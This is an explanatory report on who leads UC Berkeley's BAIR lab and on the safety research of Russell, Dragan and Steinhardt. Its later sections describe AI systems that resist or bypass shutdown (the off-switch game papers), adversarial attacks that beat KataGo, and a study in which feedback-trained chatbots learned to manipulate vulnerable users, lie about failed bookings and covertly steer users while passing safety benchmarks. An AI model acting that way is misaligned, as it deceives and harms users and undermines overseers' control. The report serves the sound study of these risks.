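# Who leads UC Berkeley's BAIR Lab, and which of its faculty work on AI safety

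## What BAIR is and who has directed it

Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) is a laboratory that the University of California, Berkeley formed in 2016. It brings together the university's professors of computer vision, machine learning, natural language processing, planning and robotics, who also run their own research groups. According to biographies written at different times, its co-directors are Trevor Darrell, who works on computer vision, and Pieter Abbeel, who works on robot learning.

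Neither of them became known for work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Other Berkeley professors did, including Stuart Russell, who founded the separate Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016, and BAIR's Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt. Readers can therefore infer fairly little about how much safety research BAIR does from who directs it, and a director probably has less control over what the lab studies than one might expect from the title.

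### Size and premises

The earliest dated description of BAIR comes from Huawei (2016), which was about to fund the lab. On October 11, 2016, the company announced a US$1 million fund for AI research at Berkeley and described BAIR as "newly founded", with over two dozen faculty and more than a hundred graduate students. One of the themes it listed as meant to cut across the lab's fields was "human-compatible AI", the phrase in the name of Russell's center, so BAIR's interests included something close to safety within its first year.

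At that point the lab had no shared floor of its own. In May 2017 the Berkeley Science Review (2017) described one of BAIR's main robots on the seventh floor of Sutardja Dai Hall. Wave Computing, a chip company that had just become a partner, said in its press release *Wave Collaborates with UC Berkeley’s BAIR Open Research Alliance* (2019) that BAIR would move that summer into 27,000 square feet of a new building, Berkeley Way West. More than a dozen faculty and 120 students would get space there, and the lab would set aside as many places again for visitors from companies and from BAIR groups housed elsewhere.

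The finished floor came later and was somewhat smaller. Education Snapshots' *University of California, Berkeley College of Engineering*, an entry in a catalog of school architecture, gives the completion year as 2020 and the area as 22,000 square feet, the whole eighth floor. The space includes what the designers call "lablets", rooms inside the lab for joint research with outside partners. *The collective path*, a page by the architects, Blitz, puts the number of faculty at more than 20. That is lower than Huawei's "over two dozen", which would make sense if some groups never moved in.

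BAIR may have moved again since. Berkeley Startup Cluster's *AI & Robotics*, an undated page for local businesses, places the lab in the Gateway, the new home of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society. This is a single source from outside the lab.

### What a director directs

BAIR's professors have their own groups, students and grants, so the lab works differently from a company, where the head of research can usually assign people to projects. Abbeel directs the Berkeley Robot Learning Lab and Dragan runs InterACT, and both groups are part of BAIR. Money can reach such a group without passing through BAIR. UC Berkeley's *Partnering with industry to drive innovation and impact* says companies can either fund one researcher or team under an agreement arranged by the university's Industry Alliances Office or join a membership program.

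BAIR's membership program, the BAIR Open Research Commons (BAIR Commons), started in 2019 with Amazon, Facebook, Google, Samsung and Wave Computing as partners. The fullest account of how it works is from Facebook AI (2019), then Facebook's research arm. Every project needs a BAIR student, a Berkeley professor and a researcher from the partner company. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision professor who then held posts at both Berkeley and Facebook, described this as a triangle with a research project inside it. Facebook and BAIR planned up to eight such projects a year for five years, and a Facebook scientific committee led by the researcher Piotr Dollár was to find suitable ones.

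Facebook expected the researchers to publish everything and release their code. Wave Computing said that Berkeley and all the commercial partners would share the results and intellectual property of every project. The two descriptions are compatible, but Wave Computing's makes it clearer that members get a share in work that other members helped pay for.

The companies' contributions vary. Microsoft Research, also a partner, supports the doctoral students on its joint projects and supplies computing time on Azure, its cloud service. For an academic lab, the computing time may matter as much as the money, since training large models costs far more than most grants cover. The program was still adding members in late 2024, when Clarifai (2024), which sells computer vision software, announced that it had joined.

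The directors' role seems to be mostly outward-facing. Malik announced the Facebook partnership, and Darrell welcomed Wave Computing in 2019 and Clarifai in 2024. Presumably the directors also have a say in how the lab divides space and common funds, though the new floor's designers answered to a large steering committee. Nothing in the arrangements that Facebook and Wave Computing described lets a director tell a colleague to take up safety research or drop another line of work. A director could look for partners willing to fund safety research, but could do little to stop a professor with outside funding from pursuing it.

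If a good share of projects start through the triangle, companies also have a subtler influence, because topics that interest their researchers have an easier path than topics that don't. In 2019 Facebook's list of topics was robotics, computer vision, reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error to raise a numerical score) and computational linguistics. Safety was not listed as a topic, though it could fit under some of these.

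### The directors since 2016

Three people have held the title of director, and Darrell's role is the best documented. Wave Computing called him co-director in March 2019, and Clarifai called him a co-founder in November 2024. The organizers of the 2025 Embedded Vision Summit, an industry conference, introduced him as the professor who "founded and co-leads" BAIR, the Commons and a driving research consortium.

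In June 2019, Facebook AI described Malik as "a founding director of BAIR". Neither this description nor any later title shows whether he was still a director at the time.

Abbeel's co-directorship apparently goes back to 2016, but the evidence for it is undated. *Pieter Abbeel*, a profile from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, lists him as co-director. So does a profile from KVAB, the Royal Flemish Academy of Belgium for Science and the Arts. The KVAB profile mentions an award from 2022, so he was probably still co-director in that year or later. Neither profile shows that he kept the post after Amazon hired him in 2024.

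The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI)'s *Our People* says that Dragan helped found BAIR and sits on its steering committee. Her role links the lab's management to safety research, but it does not make her a director. The page is undated, and its entries come from different years. One professor "will be joining" Princeton in July 2018, while another is recruiting students for the fall of 2025, so Dragan's entry could be from any point in between. The page also lists Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, as BAIR's head of strategic outreach.

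The current list of directors is therefore unconfirmed. The titles above come from companies, a conference, an academy and other parts of the university rather than BAIR's own website, where a change in 2025 or 2026 would most likely appear first. Darrell probably still co-leads the lab, since the 2025 description is recent and specific. It is less certain that Abbeel does, because he has since taken a very large job elsewhere.

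### Trevor Darrell

Darrell earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1996, spent three years at a private research company, taught at MIT from 1999 and came to Berkeley in 2008. His best-known work dates from around 2014, when researchers were finding out how much they could do with convolutional networks, which are neural networks that detect small patterns in an image and combine them into larger ones.

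Researchers at the time were asking whether a network trained for one task had learned anything useful for another. In the 2014 paper *DeCAF*, Darrell and colleagues took a network trained to recognize objects, extracted the numerical features it computed before giving its answer, and used them for other tasks, such as recognizing scenes or telling apart closely related categories. The paper looks more important today because developers now normally build AI systems by training a large network once and then adapting it many times.

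R-CNN, from the same year, was a joint work of Ross Girshick, Jeff Donahue, Darrell and Malik, and so of two of BAIR's later directors. It dealt with detection, which is harder than naming what a picture shows because the system also has to find where each object is. R-CNN splits the problem up:

- A first procedure, which knows nothing about particular kinds of objects, proposes regions of the image that might contain one.
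- A convolutional network turns each region into a set of features.
- A classifier uses the features to decide whether the region shows, for example, a dog, a chair or nothing of interest.

The method did substantially better than earlier ones on PASCAL VOC, then a standard benchmark for object detection. In 2015 Darrell, Jonathan Long and Evan Shelhamer presented networks that take an image of any size and label each pixel by what it shows.

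Much of this work ran on Caffe, open-source software for building and training convolutional networks. Darrell's group released it in 2014, and it quickly became one of the most widely used tools of its kind. Caffe may have done more for the field than any single result, because other labs could repeat and extend the experiments without writing the code from scratch. In 2024 DeCAF, R-CNN and Caffe each won an award for lasting influence.

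The other large strand is driving. Darrell founded and co-leads Berkeley DeepDrive, an industrial consortium, and from 2015 to 2021 he was faculty director of PATH, Berkeley's research center for transportation technology. A car that fails to see a pedestrian is a safety problem, but a different one from alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people want. Better perception does not help much if the system has the wrong goal.

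Darrell has extensive business ties, even for his field. As of 2025 he was president of Prompt AI, which he co-founded, and advised several other companies. He had earlier advised about a dozen more. This experience qualifies him well for his work recruiting corporate partners for the lab.

### Pieter Abbeel

Abbeel, born in Antwerp in 1977, wrote his Stanford thesis on apprenticeship learning under Andrew Ng and joined Berkeley in 2008. In apprenticeship learning, a machine learns a skill from an expert's demonstrations. This is useful in robotics when, for example, a good helicopter pilot can fly a maneuver but can't easily write a formula that scores how well it went. Abbeel's algorithms learned to fly aerobatics that, according to CHAI, only exceptional human pilots can manage. His Berkeley group later built the first robot system that could reliably pick up and fold a crumpled piece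 of laundry.

He then moved toward deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. This work included BRETT (Berkeley Robot for the Elimination of Tedious Tasks), a person-sized robot that was still learning basic motor skills when the Berkeley Science Review visited in 2017. CHAI counts Abbeel among its faculty and lists AI safety last among his six research interests. Its entry for him mentions neither of his later employers, so it is probably some years out of date.

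Abbeel worked partly at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. In October 2017, he and three of his students founded the company that became Covariant, which built AI models for robots. In August 2024, Amazon licensed Covariant's models and hired its founders. Amazon did not buy the company, though some reports call the deal an acquisition. At Amazon, Abbeel at first also helped David Luan, who had come from the startup Adept, with a new lab in San Francisco. According to The Robot Report, the lab was to build agents that use computers and web browsers the way people do. Amazon has since closed the lab.

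Abbeel took on his present role in December 2025. In a message to employees that Amazon also published, chief executive Andy Jassy put him in charge of frontier model research, "the team that builds the base model", and said he would continue his work with the robotics team. Fortune (2025) still described him as a Berkeley professor when it reported the change. Two jobs at Amazon and a professorship would seem to leave him little time to run a lab.

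The team then became central to Amazon's plans. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company stopped developing most of its existing models and moved the resources to Frontier Model Research, "led by Pieter Abbeel", which was to produce a single new flagship. The group released that model, Ergo, on December 1, and the announcement (Amazon, 2026) lists the group as its author, with no individual named as author. Abbeel very likely still leads the group, but the latest source that names him as its leader dates from July 30, four months before the release.

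Ergo is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that make it work. According to Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, it has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time to save computation. Peter DeSantis, the Amazon executive whose organization includes the group, said that Ergo was not quite as good as the latest closed models, "but it's close". How close it is depends a lot on the test. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Ergo scored 74.2, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 71.2. On Amazon's own set of very long tasks, it scored 20.5, the highest of any open-weight model tested, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, that the model keeps Amazon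 in the competition but "doesn't leapfrog anyone".

The license lets organizations modify Ergo, run it on their own hardware and pass it on, subject to an acceptable use policy. The policy restrains users legally but not technically, because Amazon can't watch what happens on someone else's machines or take the model back. Whether to release weights on those terms is a safety decision, and probably a more important one than any that comes with co-directing BAIR.

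## How BAIR relates to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI

CHAI is a separate center from BAIR, with its own director, mission, staff and donors. However, CHAI's *Progress Report* for the year to May 2023 (Russell, 2023) describes the center as "embedded within" BAIR. This seems to mean that the two share people more than management. Several professors belong to both, and they and their students wrote much of the research that made CHAI known.

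### Staff, donors and Russell's role

CHAI's mission is narrower than BAIR's. It aims to turn AI research toward "provably beneficial systems", which are proven, not just tested, to work in both expected and unexpected situations. BAIR has no such common aim. CHAI also has faculty at Cornell, Michigan and Princeton.

Besides Abbeel and Dragan, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) lists Emma Pierson, another Berkeley professor affiliated with BAIR, among its faculty. Pierson works mainly on inequality and health care, so belonging to both bodies doesn't make someone a safety researcher. Mark Nitzberg, who holds posts at both, is the clearest administrative link. Some entries on CHAI's list are outdated, so it is better evidence that these ties existed than that they all still do. It can also be unclear which body a job belongs to. CHAI lists Paria Rashidinejad as its own research fellow,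 while the 2023 report lists her as a postdoc at BAIR.

CHAI's money has come largely from philanthropy. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended that the foundation Good Ventures give CHAI a founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Later grants from the two added more than $12 million, some of it for work with the World Economic Forum. Individual projects also drew on other money. The 2016 paper that set out CHAI's main idea had support from CHAI, the Future of Life Institute, US defense research programs and Berkeley DeepDrive, the consortium led by BAIR director Darrell.

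Russell still appears to direct CHAI in 2026, and he is also its public voice. In the year to May 2023, CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers, while Russell gave hundreds of talks and interviews and signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the largest AI systems. He also met officials at 10 Downing Street, the staff of several US senators and negotiators of the European Union's AI Act. CHAI credits him with getting the draft Act to class recommender systems, which choose what people see online, as "high-risk". He also argued in *Nature* for a ban on AI weapons.

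### Assistance games

Russell's technical proposal starts from the difficulty of writing down what people want. If a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, the robot can score highest by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from behavior, avoids some of this difficulty but creates other problems. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring the person coffee, not to seek coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible may be a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare beans are.

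*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) proposed a model that deals with both problems. Researchers now usually call this model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine. At each step both see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a_H and a_R. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the machine starts with only a probability distribution over possible values of θ, which it updates as it watches the person.

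Because the machine's score is the person's actual reward, the machine gains from learning θ and the person gains from teaching it. The paper's example shows how far this can change behavior. A person can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are very slightly better:

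- If the person makes two staples, the robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90 more. The total reward is 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9.
- If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that the two matter about equally and makes 50 of each. The total is 1 + 50 = 51.

The person gives up 0.02 of reward in the first round to gain about 4 in the second. A robot that assumed the person was an expert maximizing immediate reward would misinterpret this choice, because such an expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

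Some evidence suggests that people behave like this. In a user study for *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), participants chose ingredients while a robot tried to work out the recipe. They did better with a robot designed for the assistance game than with one that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. One participant described picking ingredients to rule out wrong recipes quickly.

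### The off-switch game

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't reach the goal afterward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, again with Abbeel and Russell, asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. They reduced the question to one decision. A robot is considering an action worth u to a person, and has only a probability distribution over u. It has three options:

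- It can act at once and bypass the person. This is worth E[u], the average of u over the robot's beliefs.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational person who knows u allows the action if u is positive and presses the switch if u is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of u and 0, so its expected value is E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to u being positive and some to u being negative.

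Suppose u is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 8 − 4 = 4. Waiting is worth 8, because the person blocks the action in the bad case. Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e. Waiting is better than acting only when e is below 1/3.

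The robot's confidence matters as much as the person's competence. If the robot puts the chance of the bad outcome at 0.01 instead of 0.2, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. A person who errs 2% of the time is then too unreliable for the robot to consult. Sometimes we want the robot to act without consulting the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

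Their own model of error is more forgiving than a fixed e, because people in it err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(u) is the probability that the person allows an action worth u, π′ is its slope, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow u. The second is what the robot's expected loss would be if the interruptions were random.

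A robot that is too uncertain can't tell which action is worth proposing, so designers shouldn't simply maximize its uncertainty. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

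In the model, the person is also the robot's only source of information about u. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn about u from that source, and then decide for itself.

### When the robot's model is wrong

The theorem depends on the robot having sound beliefs about u. Carey (2017) pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that people want an off switch mainly for when something in the system is unsound.

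In Carey's example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot computes 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it calculates that the action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the action even if the person orders it to shut down. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, in which case the person loses 50. This contributes an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can gain on average from all the other cases.

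Hard-wiring the robot to obey a shutdown order fixes this version. The person asks for the safe alternative, shuts the robot down if it does anything else, and gets 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid situations where the person could give the order, the loss returns. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't work either, because a healthy robot would then shut down too.

Earlier in 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and Smitha Milli had offered a partial answer in *Should Robots be Obedient?* Their robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts those orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying permanently. Carey replied that a robot that confuses two different actions could pass this test perfectly and still carry out the wrong one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) left open whether the framework's reliance on uncertainty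 was a strength or a flaw.

Carey and Tom Everitt later made the conditions more exact in *Human Control* (2023), proving that a CIRL system will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. The system must know a hidden variable that the person may be able to observe, and must know whatever else the person has observed. It must be able to shut itself down, and the person must never request shutdown needlessly. The first three conditions are demanding for a system that may be malfunctioning.

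Carey's objection seems right. Uncertainty about goals can give a machine a reason to accept shutdown, but a bug in the same part of the code could remove that reason, so a designer can't rely on it. Carey still thought it feasible to describe within CIRL a small, verified shutdown module that would work even if the rest of the system were faulty.

### When the person knows less than the machine

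The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a CHAI paper that Russell co-wrote, drops this assumption.

In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

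| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So a perfectly rational person and a perfectly loyal assistant can both be better off when the assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch.

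Telling the person more, an obvious remedy, can make the assistant ask less often. Garber and colleagues gave a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 and two new types of code. The best plan is for the assistant to ask every time if the person sees only the first digit of the version, but to run one type without asking if the person sees the whole number. The person can then infer from a request that the code is of the other type, and can make good use of that hint with the full version number. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can also make it ask less often.

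Always deferring to the person is again among the assistant's best plans if the person knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can pass on all of it. This holds even if neither knows the full state of the world. Neither condition looks easy to meet for a very capable system.

Bypassing the person matters even in these examples, where it is good for them, because of Carey's point that the assistant is right to act alone only if its payoffs are right. From outside, an assistant acting alone for good reasons may look just like one acting on a sign error.

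### A Minecraft assistant

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny settings, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) addresses a much larger game. Russell and Dragan co-authored the paper, and Open Philanthropy's grant to CHAI helped fund the work. In the game, a person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. An assistant helps without seeing the house plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities. Each correct block earns both players +1, and each incorrect block earns both −1.

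PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after tuning, the assistant built only about 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which the researchers warned could be dangerous because an assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

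AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, then uses these predictions to compare possible actions. In tests with a simulated person, the assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

To make the simulated person resemble a real one, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and combined some planning with a model that imitated them. They then tested the resulting assistant, AssistanceZero, on 16 new participants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated a human expert, and with a human expert. Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness,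 the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant removed one wrong block, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but weaker evidence that they beat the methods behind today's chatbots. The imitator learned how to assist from only nine sessions with the expert, and the study didn't compare assistance games with full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It also didn't test shutdown.

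The researchers sketched how the method might replace RLHF. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the user without completing the task would score badly. But this only works if the judge is hard to fool and the simulated user is similar enough to real users.

### The Go study

CHAI's case for provable safety rests partly on evidence that impressive systems can fail badly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) is one example. Tony Wang of MIT and Adam Gleave, then a CHAI doctoral student who was also at the research organization FAR AI, were equal lead authors. Russell and BAIR's Sergey Levine gave guidance and feedback.

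They trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent could run KataGo's network to see how it would respond, but couldn't read its internal parameters. The first successful strategy got KataGo to end the game too early, and a simple rule against passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained against the protected version and found a more serious weakness. The new opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo often rates its chance of winning above 99% until a move or so before the capture.

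The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for KataGo to play well beyond human strength. At 10 million positions per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacking program took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program loses to human amateurs, so it isn't generally better at Go than KataGo. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the attack from the program's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

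KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from such ring positions. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. When KataGo searched 100,000, the attacker won 17.5% of 40 games. The defense made the attack require more computation, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more such training might eventually make it impractical.

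Changing the type of network didn't solve the problem. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a professional-level program built on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, and ring attacks beat it too. The researchers suspected that the cause was self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself and may never encounter the positions it misjudges. They concluded that a robust Go program may be possible but will probably need significant design changes.

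AssistanceZero, an algorithm for assistance games, adapts the same family of methods as KataGo. It learns from a simulated person instead of from itself, so it too could have blind spots wherever real people behave differently from the simulation. A study with 16 cooperative participants would probably not reveal them.

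## Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt: faculty whose main subject is safety

Anca Dragan co-wrote several of the assistance-game papers. She has a computer science degree from Bremen and a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon. Her Berkeley group, InterACT, works on robots that have to act around people. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the group's algorithms cover how a robot coordinates with its users as well as how it does its own task. Much of her safety research is about the gap between what people want and what they manage to tell a machine.

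Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of statistics, mostly studies how people can find out what a finished AI system has learned to do.

### Inverse reward design

Designers usually write a robot's reward function with a few situations in mind and check that the robot behaves well in those. When the robot later meets a situation nobody thought of, it keeps following the same function. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Abbeel, Russell and Dragan, proposed a way for the robot to notice that this has happened.

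Their example is an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, using dirt paths and avoiding grass. She doesn't anticipate that the robot might encounter lava. Its perception system has only learned to recognize dirt, grass and targets, so its reading for lava is meaningless, and the reward for crossing lava could be anything. A robot that takes its reward function literally may drive into the lava.

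The alternative is for the robot to treat the function as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she picked a function that led to good behavior in the places where she tested it. Let w stand for how much Alice really values each kind of terrain, and w̃ for the values she wrote down. The probability that she would write w̃ is then proportional to

exp(β w · φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average amount of each terrain that the robot crosses if it follows w̃ in the training environment, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution over w from w̃.

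The training environment had no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, and Alice's real opinion of lava drops out of the formula. She would have been just as likely to write the same function if she loved lava. The robot therefore learns a lot about how she values dirt and grass, but nothing about how she values lava.

An exact calculation would take too much computing, because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every function Alice might have written. One shortcut is to work out how the robot would behave in training under w̃, pretend that an expert demonstrated this behavior β times, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations.

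Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose the robot gains 10 for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. A short route takes four steps, one of them across unfamiliar ground, and a long route takes eight steps over dirt. The robot thinks the unfamiliar square is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or +20. The short route is worth 6 on average and the long one 2, so a robot that maximizes its average reward takes the short route, as it would if it had no doubts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot compare worst cases, which here are −14 for the short route and 2 for the long one, so it takes the long route.

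This kind of caution depends heavily on what counts as zero reward when the robot works out the worst case. A poor choice can make the robot favor one action almost regardless of the evidence. In a preliminary comparison, the best choice was the average terrain from training, which makes the robot fall back on something like the behavior Alice had already seen. The researchers expected the right choice to vary by situation.

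They tested the method on small grid maps by counting how often the robot entered lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. In the easier versions, the robot had a separate signal for each type of terrain. In the harder ones, it received only 50 numbers per square, and the designer had built nothing to detect lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one in both versions. It also coped with a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designer intended. When two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, it went to a target that both recognized.

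The method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier labeled some lava squares "target" before the robot could account for uncertainty about them. This case seems more worrying because real robots usually pass their observations through a similar learned system.

A robot that avoids whatever is unfamiliar also avoids good surprises. In the example above, the new square could have been worth +20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised this objection themselves, and added that the method needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. They also assumed that designers make random errors, whereas real designers may all tend to forget the same things. Carey's criticism of the off-switch game also applies here, since the robot's uncertainty is only useful if the model that produces it is sound.

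A natural solution is for the robot to ask the designer questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the system choose pairs or sets of reward functions for the designer to compare, picking the most informative questions. Designers can usefully compare two mediocre behaviors without knowing what the best one is. The approach did substantially better than the original method in test environments, and could infer complicated rewards from questions about simple ones. But it doesn't help much if the designer doesn't know that lava exists and the system has no way to mention it.

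### Learning to influence the people who give the ratings

Inverse reward design treats what the designer wants as fixed, but a system that learns from people's approval can also score well by manipulating them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether chatbots would learn to do this. Carroll and Dragan (the last-named author) were the team's Berkeley members.

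The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. It talked with simulated users, and other language models played the users and supplied a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, had it hold new conversations, and repeated the process. They used about 128,000 starting prompts in four settings:

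- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for harmful behavior such as drug use.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error.
- In advice chats, users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time.
- In political chats, users revealed their views through their questions.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the drawbacks of risky choices, and agreed with extreme political opinions. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

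In that first experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with most users rewarding good advice. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognize them from cues in their background and behaved well with nearly everyone else.

Training can encourage harm even if only a small minority of users is vulnerable. Suppose harmful encouragement pleases 2% of users and sound advice pleases the other 98%. A chatbot that treats everyone alike does best by giving sound advice, which gets 98% approval. One that can tell the groups apart can get 100% by giving each group what pleases it. Average approval rises only slightly, but training still rewards harmful encouragement in each conversation with a vulnerable user.

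The obvious fixes did not work well. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the therapy behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Using GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to filter out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking chats the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips, for example by bringing up the weather in New York. That is probably worse for monitoring, because a user will eventually discover a missing ticket but may never realize that the chatbot steered them away from buying one.

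Existing tests mostly failed to detect the change. After training with users of whom 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot scored the same as before on public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not remove the harmful behavior.

The study's main weakness is that it involved no real users. The researchers built vulnerable users into the simulation, and in the main version they gave the chatbot a description that implied a user was gullible or too dependent on it. So the 2% is an assumption, not a measurement of how common such people are. Williams and colleagues replied that repeated trials on real people would be expensive and, for topics like drug use, ethically difficult. They also found that the effect persisted without the explicit hint about gullibility, and pointed to a separate study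 in which a model trained on feedback from real annotators misled them.

I think

 this reply mostly succeeds. The study can't show how much manipulation today's chatbots do, but it does show that training on approval will find vulnerable users if they exist and give themselves away. Paid raters are less exposed, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge its answer. The models were also small by current standards. Attempts to train over conversations of up to ten turns were too unstable to make the manipulation noticeably worse, so the results say little about slower forms of influence.

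### Dragan's role at Google DeepMind

Dragan is both an associate professor at Berkeley and Director, AI Safety and Alignment, at Google DeepMind, according to *Anca Dragan*, an undated profile from the research organization FAR AI. An unsigned profile on me.sh, also titled *Anca Dragan*, adds that she leads the teams responsible for the safety of Google's Gemini models and is on leave from Berkeley. The unsigned profile is weak evidence, but a leave would fit a job of that size.

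Dragan doesn't seem to be Google DeepMind's only head of safety. In a 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours introduced Rohin Shah as the company's head of AGI alignment and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. While at Berkeley, Shah was one of two lead authors on *Active Inverse Reward Design*. His title overlaps with Dragan's, and it's unclear from the titles whether he reports to her.

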